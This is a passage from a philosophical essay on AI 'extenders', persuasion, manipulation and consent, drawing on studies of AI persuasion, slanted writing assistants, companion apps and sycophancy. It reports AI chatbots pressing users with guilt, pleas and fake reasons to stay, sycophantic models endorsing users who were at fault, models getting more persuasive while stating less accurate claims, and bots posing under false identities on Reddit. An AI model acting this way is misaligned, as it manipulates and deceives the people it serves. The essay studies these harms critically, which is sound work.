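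Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. Among the models tested as their developers had released them, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 11.76 percentage points compared with a control group.

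Conversation with a model was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

The researchers had the models try eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. The researchers also made models more persuasive by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change the participant's mind, then sending that reply. For a small open model that can run on a laptop, this raised the effect from about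 6 points to 9.

The researchers then used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. Training and prompting that made the tested models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The humans included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for their research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

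| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with the different groups of humans. AI also affected what people did, raising more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

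These results are a problem for anyone who judges interventions by their effects alone. By Douglas's measures of importance and permanence, a conversation that changes someone's politics for a month arguably affects that person more than a current that cheers Lucien up for a week, yet most people would think the current worse. Levy could answer that the effects include any change in the person's ability to weigh reasons, which the conversation may leave intact. But then the method still matters, because one has to know how an influence worked to tell whether it left that ability intact.

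### Volume, falsehood and personal targeting

The 2026 experiments give unusually direct evidence about the effect of volume. The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead in persuasiveness over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the limit changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Even with the limit, the AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

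A sensible person should be persuaded more by 25 good reasons than by five, so presenting many arguments doesn't necessarily bypass anyone's reasoning. It becomes a problem when the listener has no time to tell good reasons from bad ones. Participants changed their views most in conditions where the models' claims were less accurate, which suggests that they weren't filtering out the false claims very well. A more direct test would replace some true claims with equally plausible false ones and see whether people changed their views any less.

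A large number of arguments could also influence people by exhausting them. Imagine that Reko's assistant recommends that he leave his choir and gives two reasons, but he disagrees. If it produces 20 more every evening, all of them true, he may eventually leave because he is tired of answering. To judge whether reasons moved him, one could ask whether the same number of arguments would have made him give up something he had excellent reasons to keep. If so, the influence fails Douglas's test, even though every sentence was an argument. A limit on length and repetition would help when an extender argues for something its user didn't ask about, but it would be a nuisance to a user who had asked for a thorough explanation.

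Falsehood is a different problem, because a lie usually works through the listener's reasoning. The listener draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise. In 2024 Douglas treated deception as a borderline case of interference with the mind. Stretching the reasoning test to cover every lie would be a mistake, because lying is objectionable whether or not it bypasses the listener's judgement. For Helen, who can't check the names her glasses give her, accuracy matters at least as much as respect for her reasoning.

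The setting in which an argument is made may also matter. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the online setting, using the example of someone searching for ideas about a healthier diet. An AI extender could improve that setting by sorting what its user reads, or make it worse by supplying only one side's arguments to a user who has stopped looking elsewhere.

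Personal targeting had little effect in the 2025 experiments. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party as well. Targeting added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. This is reassuring about political chatbots that know a few facts about a voter, but much less so about a device that has followed one person's speech, gaze and movements for years, because none of the models had comparable data.

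Tailoring an argument can even show respect for someone's reasoning. A good teacher picks examples the pupil will understand, and Reko's assistant would do well to mention his children if the choir keeps him from seeing them. Picking the moment when he is least able to resist is different. The reasons for renewing a subscription are the same at breakfast as at eleven at night, so if the assistant waits until eleven because Reko is tired by then, it is relying partly on his tiredness to persuade him.

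## Hidden steering and manipulation

If Reko knew that his assistant saved its subscription offers for eleven at night, he could wait until morning to answer. The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the covertness matters because people who are unaware of an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it.

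### Writing assistants with a slant

The account fits influences that users don't notice, and a slanted writing assistant is a well-studied example. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either for or against social media, and they had to repeat the instruction as the text grew because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's opinion.

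People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so laziness doesn't fully explain the effect. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few participants noticed the slant, with only 10% calling the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant shared their view and 30% when it didn't.

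Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers followed up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions that favoured the tests moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

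Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

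This is a problem for the hidden-influence account. The warned participants knew about the bias, so in one sense it wasn't hidden from them, yet it affected them as much as the others. If the influence still counts as hidden because they didn't know how it worked, then so does a great deal of ordinary influence, since few people could say why a friend's enthusiasm is catching. Nobody else knows how the bias worked either. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci considers three explanations: people may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the suggested arguments come to mind more easily.

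Neither study shows whether the shifts last or add up. That matters for someone like Reko, whose assistant drafts his messages every day.

### Appeals in plain sight

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, use emotional tactics to keep users from ending a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used such a tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, did. Flourish is meant to support mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

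The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could end the conversation at once by pressing a button and confirming, or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Average extra time, in seconds | Average extra messages |
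|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A refusal to let the user go, with an imaginary grab at the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea to stay, because Jessie exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The grab and the plea are obvious tactics. In a sample of participants who kept writing after one of the tactics, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and some called Jessie creepy or weird. They still stayed longer, on average, than people who got an ordinary goodbye. Many of those who stayed were just being polite. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the longer stays.

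The hidden-influence account of manipulation has trouble explaining what is wrong with a chatbot's plea to stay when users know it is trying to keep them. A defender could say that the commercial motive was hidden, but disclosing that the company earns more if users stay would hardly make the plea acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues lean towards the view that manipulation has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. Jessie's grab at the arm fits neither category. Carroll and colleagues take coercion to mean leaving someone only one acceptable option, and these users were under pressure but had a button that ended the conversation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how to define manipulation for the EU's ban, takes the more cautious position that covertness is a good proxy for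 manipulation but that relying on it backfires in some cases.

The experiment doesn't show that much harm was done. An ordinary goodbye leaves nothing to reply to, so some of the difference may come from being asked or told something interesting. A person who stays for 40 seconds to scold a chatbot loses very little. The most effective tactic also resembles what friends do when they remember one more thing to say at the door, though Jessie's version is suspect because there may have been nothing more to say.

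### Faulty states and careless methods

The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to put people into a faulty mental state, which can be a false belief, a desire out of line with their reasons or an emotion that the situation doesn't warrant. They needn't hide what they are doing. On this account, Jessie's plea is manipulative because it invites guilt about abandoning a program that, as far as anyone knows, won't miss the user. The plea counts as manipulative even though guilt failed to move the participants, because Noggle judges the attempt. A frightened friend who begs someone to stay is different on this account, since sympathy for the friend would be fitting. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which frighten people without telling them anything new. On Noggle's account, these are acceptable as long as the fear is proportionate to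 the danger.

Noggle's account misses some forms of pressure. Suppose an AI companion turns curt for a day whenever its user leaves early, and she stays to avoid this. She correctly expects the curtness, reasonably dislikes it, and makes a sensible choice by staying. None of her mental states is faulty, yet many people would say that the device manipulates her. Carroll and colleagues report that Noggle's own survey of the field lists pressure as one of three common ways to understand manipulation, alongside trickery and bypassing reason.

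In Noggle's original version, the influencer's own standards determine what counts as a fault, so a doctor who sincerely believes that patients ought to be terrified isn't manipulating them by terrifying them. This is debatable even for doctors, and it is harder still to apply to a device that has no opinion about what its user ought to feel.

Michael Klenk's account avoids this difficulty. Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it gets results and is indifferent to whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. An app that tries many farewells and keeps whichever one holds users longest is clearly manipulative on this account. The curt companion is manipulative too, if its maker kept the curtness because it worked.

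Carelessness of this sort is very common, though. Ilari's watch buzzes because buzzing calms him, and its designers may never have thought about his reasons. Most people wouldn't call the watch manipulative, perhaps because he chose it to calm him. The account can also miss people who care a great deal about how their victims reason. If a shopping assistant displays a forged price comparison, the forger needs the user to study the figures and reason correctly from them. Klenk could answer that the forger doesn't care whether the user sees the real reasons. That seems right, but then reasoning well has to include starting from the truth, which brings the account closer to Noggle's.

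Someone judging an extender doesn't have to decide which account of manipulation is correct. The curt companion would be objectionable even if philosophers agreed not to call it manipulation. Each account describes a different fault, and a device can have one without the others.

### Planting beliefs and erasing them

When an extender stores what its user would otherwise remember, someone can change the user's beliefs without talking to the user. Clowes and colleagues report that Carter, in 2021, distinguished two kinds of tampering with an extended mind: planting new beliefs and erasing existing ones. The intruder who changed 53rd Street to 43rd Street in Otto's notebook did both.

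The two accounts can differ on cases involving Helen's glasses. A fraudster could give her a false belief by getting the glasses to label him as her nephew, and a relative who owes her money could remove a true one by deleting the loan from her diary. A visitor might notice the false label but would see no sign of the deletion, and Helen won't miss an entry she doesn't remember. The hidden-influence account easily covers both acts. Noggle's fits the false label better, because the deletion mainly leaves Helen without a true belief rather than with a false one.

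An AI extender could produce much the same gap while keeping every record intact. If Reko's assistant never brings up his choir when it plans his week, the rehearsal times stay in its memory but play no part in his decisions. The omission would be harder to prove than a deletion, and the maker could truthfully say that nobody had removed anything.

Clowes and colleagues have doubts about a consent rule like Vold and Hernández-Orallo's that would cover every change to a person's extended mind. They worry that the rule would make anonymous use of an extender harder, because a maker can ask only the users it can contact. This seems a minor problem for glasses with a monthly subscription, whose maker already has the customer's details. They also note that a person can serve as somebody else's memory. If Otto relied on Inga instead of a notebook, the rule would stop Inga from changing her own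 mind without asking him, which is a good reason to limit the rule to devices.

### When nobody intended it

The relative and the fraudster know what they are doing, but Carroll and colleagues are more interested in systems that learn to manipulate people although no designer wanted them to. The definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum seems to exclude such systems. Carroll and colleagues examine them in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

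A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions, through the things those actions affect, to its reward. Suppose Lewis's device is rewarded for raising his score, and he works harder when anxious. One path from prompt to reward then runs through his anxiety, so the device has an incentive to control how anxious he is. The diagram doesn't show that the device will learn to do this, but the maker can use it to identify the risk and could respond by penalising prompts that raise his anxiety.

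Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system rewarded for results over a long period has more opportunities to manipulate people than one rewarded for the next click, because making somebody addicted takes more than one step. They add that a company can create a similar pressure towards manipulation by repeatedly retraining and adjusting a simpler system and keeping whatever earns the most.

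For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends an influence if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that influence serves an objective. This doesn't require consciousness. One possible sign of intent is that the system adapts. If Lewis stopped responding to worrying prompts and the device switched to prompts that made him envy his classmates, it would look like a system pursuing an effect. If it kept sending the same prompts, his anxiety would look more like an accident. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible in either case.

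Covertness and harm are difficult to measure. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed an influence, but users may be wrong, and the question itself may lead them to say yes. To establish harm, researchers have to compare the user with how they would otherwise have turned out. People change anyway, often for the better, and the choice of comparison is partly a value judgement. Lewis could be compared with a Lewis who has no device, a better device or a patient teacher, and each comparison might lead to a different verdict.

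Flattery is probably the best-documented influence of this unintended kind. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that models trained to win people's approval have an incentive to get it by any available means. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, 51% of a model's replies said the writer was not at fault.

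In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. After eight rounds, the flattered participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to make amends. Some of this gap may come from the other chatbot persuading people to apologise, since there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The flattered participants also rated the replies' quality 9% higher and were more willing to come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title in *Science*, with 2,405 participants across three experiments, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

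Flattering AI can lead people to fall out with their friends even if no developer wants that. Users prefer flattering answers and developers train the next model on those preferences, so the flattery increases. This is clearly manipulative on Klenk's account if a training process can be careless in Klenk's sense. If manipulation requires intention, this is not manipulation, but it has the same effects.

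Intention seems to matter little in judging the influence itself, because a user who has been flattered into wrongly believing she was right is no better off if the flattery was an accident. Intention matters more for blame, and it can change over time. A developer might not have foreseen flattery the first time, but once it has seen the results and keeps training with the same ratings, it can't reasonably call the flattery an accident. The same applies to companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues show what the chatbots did when users said goodbye. The cause could be deliberate design, training on engagement or imitation of clingy characters in fiction, but any company that has read their audit now knows about the behaviour.

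### Would it survive an explanation?

A practical way to look for manipulation is to ask whether an influence would still work if it were fully explained to the user. Suppose Reko's assistant had to tell him that it waited until eleven to make its offer because he agrees to more when he is tired. He would probably refuse, and be annoyed. Ilari already knows why his watch buzzes, and the buzz still helps him. This disclosure test is useful because it doesn't depend on what the maker intended.

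However, "survive" can mean either that the influence would still work or that the user would still accept it. The slanted writing assistants worked just as well on people who had been warned, and Jessie's pleas worked on people who could see what she was doing. Both would pass if an influence only had to keep working, and the most irresistible influences would pass most easily. An explanation might also ruin something harmless. Ilari's calming routine may work partly because he believes in it, so explaining the placebo effect to him just before a match could weaken it. The better test is whether users who understood the influence would want it to continue.

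Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when a chatbot's manipulation is explained to people during the conversation. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could see labels under the manipulative replies and open an explanation that highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described its possible aim.

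Without the explanations, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. With them, the shift was 3.3 points. The explanations worked much better than Williams-Ceci's warnings, possibly because they came at the moment of influence and pointed to particular words. But the results aren't directly comparable, because one group was asking for advice and the other was writing an essay. Smith and colleagues tested only a manipulative chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether the labels helped people to recognise manipulation or merely made them suspicious. If the labels only made people suspicious, false labels on honest advice might have reduced its influence just as much.

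Even when they could see the labels, participants didn't resist in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in 20. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points after the conversation, almost exactly as much as it did for people who saw no labels.

A bigger obstacle is finding somebody who can give the explanation. In this experiment the chatbot had to state its chosen tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan. A real manipulator wouldn't reveal its tactics. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. If an extender has learned its own methods, its maker may not know what they are. Even a complete and accurate explanation might be no use to Helen, because she may not be able to follow it or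 remember it the next time the glasses prompt her.

Another weakness of the disclosure test is that it considers only the user's approval, while flattery can also harm other people. According to The Decoder, telling participants that a flattering reply came from an AI didn't change its effect. Explaining exactly how and why the chatbot flatters them might do more, but some people would happily ask it to continue even then. Their approval wouldn't make the flattery harmless, because part of the harm falls on others, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

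## What consent permits and where it fails

Suppose the maker of Reko's assistant explained exactly how the software chooses when to act, and Reko agreed to it. An influence that would otherwise have wronged him might then become a service he had asked for. Consent works by waiving a right, so it changes only what others may do to the person who consents.

Medicine has the most developed rules about consent, and lawyers often explain them by the patient's right to bodily integrity, as Douglas and Forsberg note. But most of what an extender does to its user is psychological. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) point out in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?* that people discuss the consent requirement much less often for psychological interventions.

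### What an extender would have to ask

According to *About the right to be ill*, consent to health care is informed only if patients are competent to decide, have the relevant facts, understand them and agree voluntarily. These conditions suit a single decision about a treatment that stays the same, but each is harder to meet with an extender because it keeps changing.

A person's competence to consent can depend on the extender itself. Vold and Hernández-Orallo discuss Dana, a hypothetical woman with a learning disability who struggles to weigh several factors at once, but who makes complex decisions as well as anyone when she can set them out in a Venn diagram. It would be perverse to take the diagram away before asking for her consent. An AI extender complicates this because the company whose software helps her compare the options may profit if she chooses one of them. If Dana had to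 decide whether to buy a new version of her decision aid, it would be safer for an independent adviser to help her than the aid itself.

The information is also hard to supply. A drug's leaflet describes a substance that will be the same next year, but the maker of an extender can describe only what data it collects and what the software is designed to do, not everything it will learn. When Reko signs up, nobody knows that the assistant will learn how much more he agrees to when he is tired. The maker could give him something definite to agree to by promising limits, such as never timing an offer by his tiredness. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* reports that Italian law also requires consent to be current and patients to know the alternatives and what happens if they refuse. By that standard, an agreement made three years and six versions ago would be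 worth little.

Disclosing facts doesn't ensure that anyone understands them. Clowes and colleagues observe that many wearable devices are so easy to use that people hardly notice them, while the devices' workings and built-in biases remain obscure. A maker could check a user's understanding by asking for predictions. Ilari, for example, should be able to say roughly when his watch will buzz and who else can see the record of his moods.

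The more a user relies on a device, the harder it is to ensure that their consent is voluntary. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* distinguishes compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, from coercion, which makes it unattractive by attaching worse consequences to it. A coerced person does consent, but the pressure may make the consent invalid. Suppose the company behind Helen's glasses asks to share her diary with advertisers, and will switch off face recognition if she refuses. On the day she bought the glasses, she could have refused and gone back to her paper labels. Two years later, she would no longer know who was at the door if she refused.

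Users can therefore refuse freely when they are new and know little about what the device will do to them, but can't easily refuse once they have used it long enough to know more. A maker could reduce this problem by promising to let anyone who declines a change keep what they already have for as long as technically possible.

### The strict rule and its exceptions

Vold and Hernández-Orallo's strict rule would require informed consent for every update, withdrawal or access to data. Clowes and colleagues test it on several cases, and it works poorly in some.

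One case is the bug in the basketball display. The rule requires the maker to ask before fixing it, and anyone who hadn't yet answered would keep believing falsehoods. Clowes and colleagues doubt that even advance notice would make a practical difference.

A security patch is more urgent, because hackers can use a known flaw to get into an extender without the user's consent. Clowes and colleagues argue that the maker may have a duty to send the patch, but that it may also disrupt habits the user has built around the old version, and they see no simple answer. For most patches, though, the duty seems to outweigh the disruption, because a user can relearn a menu but can't undo what an intruder did with a year of private notes.

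Users sometimes can't realistically refuse an update. Many apps rely on services elsewhere on the internet, and when those services change, an app may stop working unless it changes too. Consent still matters in these cases, although Clowes and colleagues call it "something of a moot point." A maker that can't let users refuse an update can often let them choose when to update. It can also warn them about forced updates before they come to rely on the app.

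One worry about anonymity is that a maker can ask for consent only from users it can contact. The device can partly solve this by showing the request on its own screen without telling the maker who read it.

The rule works better for updates that look trivial to an engineer. Clowes and colleagues imagine an app that takes weeks to master, and an upgrade that keeps every function but changes how to reach it. The user becomes worse at the task, at least for a while. They also describe Anna, an architect who judges her ability partly by what she can do with her design software. A radical redesign might make her reconsider how good an architect she is, so nobody should impose one on her without warning the week before a deadline.

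The rule also rightly covers access to data, even when a company removes people's names. In another of their examples, a company called Mass Analytica stores people's notes, promises to anonymise them, and uses them to train a system that predicts which types of voter are easy to influence. The company then tries to influence some of the same people. They agreed to let it store their notes, but few would knowingly have helped build a tool to sway their own votes.

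Medicine has a distinction that could repair the rule. *Informed Consent* explains that patients who come to a doctor with a problem give implied consent to a routine examination, while risky or invasive procedures need express consent. For extenders, the division might look like this:

| Change | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting a wrong fact | Implied by the user's wish for accurate information, with a note afterwards |
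| Closing a security hole | Implied, with a notice and help with anything that now works differently |
| Moving functions that the user has learned to find | A choice of when to switch |
| Giving the software a new goal, such as longer use | Express consent |
| Using stored data for a new purpose | Express consent to that purpose |

The weak point is that the maker decides which row a change belongs in and may be tempted to call a new goal a bug fix. An outside reviewer could catch this by comparing what the software's training rewarded before and after the update.

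### Whether consent settles the matter

Under some definitions of the right to mental integrity, an intervention doesn't violate the right if the person has validly consented to it. According to *On Neurorights*, one defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their own mental states and brain data, so that nobody may read, spread or alter these without consent. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes a narrower definition by Ienca and Andorno, which sets three conditions for a threat to mental integrity: somebody directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, does so without informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm.

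Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, call this confidence in consent misguided. According to Cassinadri, they suggest that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make interfering with someone's mind permissible.

Consent isn't always necessary. *Surveying the Geneva impasse* describes a paramedic who finds an accident victim unconscious. If every medical intervention needed prior consent, the paramedic would have to withhold even basic first aid. Similarly, if Helen is about to put her hand on a hot hob, her glasses should warn her loudly even if she never agreed to loud warnings.

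Consent isn't always enough. According to a BMJ blog post, senior British judges have held that a patient's consent is valid only if the proposed treatment is "proper". *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* argues more generally that respecting people includes taking their basic interests seriously, so enslaving or torturing somebody is disrespectful even if the victim agrees.

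Ienca and Andorno could accept all this, because they define violations of only one right, and an act that doesn't violate it may still be wrong for another reason. They disagree more deeply with *A healthcare approach to mental integrity*, in which Wajnerman-Paz, Aboitiz and colleagues define mental integrity by the health and development of mental and neural functions, and distinguish it from autonomy. According to Cassinadri, they also hold that mental integrity includes aspects of the mind that nobody can sign away, because human dignity depends on them. This fits their definition, since people can agree to damage to the health of their minds and still suffer it. If the right protected only people's control over their minds, giving permission would be a way of using that control.

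Cassinadri takes a middle position on consent. A patient may accept a slight personality change in exchange for relief from an illness, if someone explained the risk beforehand. But Cassinadri tentatively holds that people can't waive their right to the basic capacity to control their own mental states, because losing it would violate their dignity.

That limit seems to be in the wrong place. A dying patient who chooses deep sedation to escape pain permanently gives up all control over her mind, and few people think her doctors violate her dignity. It seems harder to give away the power to stop somebody who keeps acting on you for their own purposes. A contract that let a company adjust Reko's wishes indefinitely, with no way to cancel, would be objectionable for some of the same reasons as a slavery contract. If he can leave at any time, he can validly agree to a lot of influence, including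 some that his friends think foolish.

### The Zurich experiment

A 2025 dispute on Reddit shows that people can object strongly to influence they never agreed to, even when it consists of arguments. Researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, the group said it had created 13 accounts, although other reports put the number in the dozens.

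The bots made more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a second model guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had started the discussion from their posting history. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* says the AI posts were reportedly three to six times more persuasive than human posts.

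The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, as "part of a disclosure step", and the moderators then told its 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

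In the researchers' defence, the forum's users had asked to have their minds changed. But their consent covered only arguments from other people speaking for themselves. Someone persuaded by a trauma counsellor's experience is treating that experience as evidence, and here the counsellor didn't exist. The users also hadn't invited anyone to profile them or enrol them in a study.

Warning users about bots would probably have made them more suspicious and spoiled the measurement. But researchers can tell people they are in a study while withholding some details. The people who wrote essays for Jakesch and colleagues had agreed to take part in research, though they didn't know that their assistant had a slant.

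The bots didn't threaten anyone's mental integrity as Ienca and Andorno define it, because they didn't manipulate neural signals directly. But the case supports Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel's objection that a separate right is superfluous, since the false identities deceived people and the profiling invaded their privacy. Telling people afterwards couldn't repair this, because a user who learned in April that a bot had changed her mind in January could complain but could no longer refuse to take part.

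### When the extender has shaped the person who agrees

The Reddit users could at least judge the experiment with minds that the bots had barely affected, but somebody who has used an extender for years has to judge it with a mind that it has already influenced.

Suppose Reko's assistant has praised him for two years whenever he handed over another decision. Now it asks whether it may answer his personal email too. He is competent, the notice he gets is accurate, he understands it, nobody pressures him, and he gladly says yes. His consent meets all four conditions, but they apply only to the moment of choice. The problem is that the previous two years of praise helped make him eager to agree.

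Parents, teachers and friends also shape what people agree to, and few people think this makes all consent invalid. But here the company asking for permission also built up the willingness to give it, and could measure which kind of praise worked best.

An extender can also hold people to what they used to want. Clowes and colleagues describe somebody who decides to go on a diet, but whose extender keeps showing them takeaway offers based on their past behaviour. Eventually a pizza arrives that the user did not order. The extender has treated an old habit as a standing instruction, even though the user has changed their mind.

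Vold and Hernández-Orallo mention the risk that patients may feel so integrated with an extender that they resist changes to it. If a change would correct a fault that had made the patient more attached to the extender, it would be hard to know how much weight to give the patient's refusal.

An update to ChatGPT shows how approval can mislead a developer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that this version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

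*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. OpenAI said that in the GPT-4o update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A thumbs-up approves a single answer. It resembles consent a little, since the user gives it freely and means it, but someone who enjoyed one compliment hasn't agreed to a more flattering chatbot for everyone. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, conceded that a single default can't capture every preference.

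Many of those people didn't depend on ChatGPT closely enough for it to be an extender, but the case still tests the strict rule. The rule would have required OpenAI to ask users before releasing the update, which might not have helped much, because plenty of people would accept an offer of a more supportive assistant. It would also have required OpenAI to ask before withdrawing the update, so users who liked the flattery could have kept it, including anyone it was encouraging to do something reckless. Reversing a harmful change after three days should require less permission than making it.

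### Consent in advance, again and against oneself

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with stored tissue samples, which they may want to use in studies nobody has planned yet. One solution is broad consent, in which donors agree to a range of future research within stated limits, and an ethics committee often reviews each study.

Broad consent suits the small daily adjustments of an extender, since Helen couldn't approve each one. But it protects her less than it protects a tissue donor, because research on a sample doesn't change the donor, who can judge a later study as well as an earlier one. The limits on consent have to cover methods as well as goals. If Helen agrees that the glasses may help her remember her medicine in whatever way works best, she has allowed them to frighten her if that works best.

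Makers can renew consent by asking again at intervals or after a major change, which gives users a chance to reconsider. But people tend to click through requests they see often, and by each new request the extender has had longer to influence them. One remedy would be to ask after users have spent some time without the extender. Vold and Hernández-Orallo recommend planned, temporary removal so that users can see what an extender contributes, as people with hearing loss do when they take out their hearing aids. Reko could decide about his email after a week without the assistant. He would know more about what it does for him, although he might say yes just because the week had been chaotic.

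Some people want an earlier decision to overrule a later one. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. A smoker who wants to quit could instruct his extender not to guide him to a tobacconist for the next three months, however much he begs.

There is a good case for following the earlier instruction if the later demand is the kind of lapse the smoker foresaw and he will be grateful once it passes. The case is much weaker if he has changed his mind for a reason. Suppose Reko tells his assistant in January to block all choir invitations for a year, for the sake of his career. In March his father dies, and he wants to sing at the funeral. An extender may be unable to tell this from a lapse, so it would be safer to delay such requests than to refuse them. Many cravings would pass within a day, and Reko could still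 sing at the funeral.

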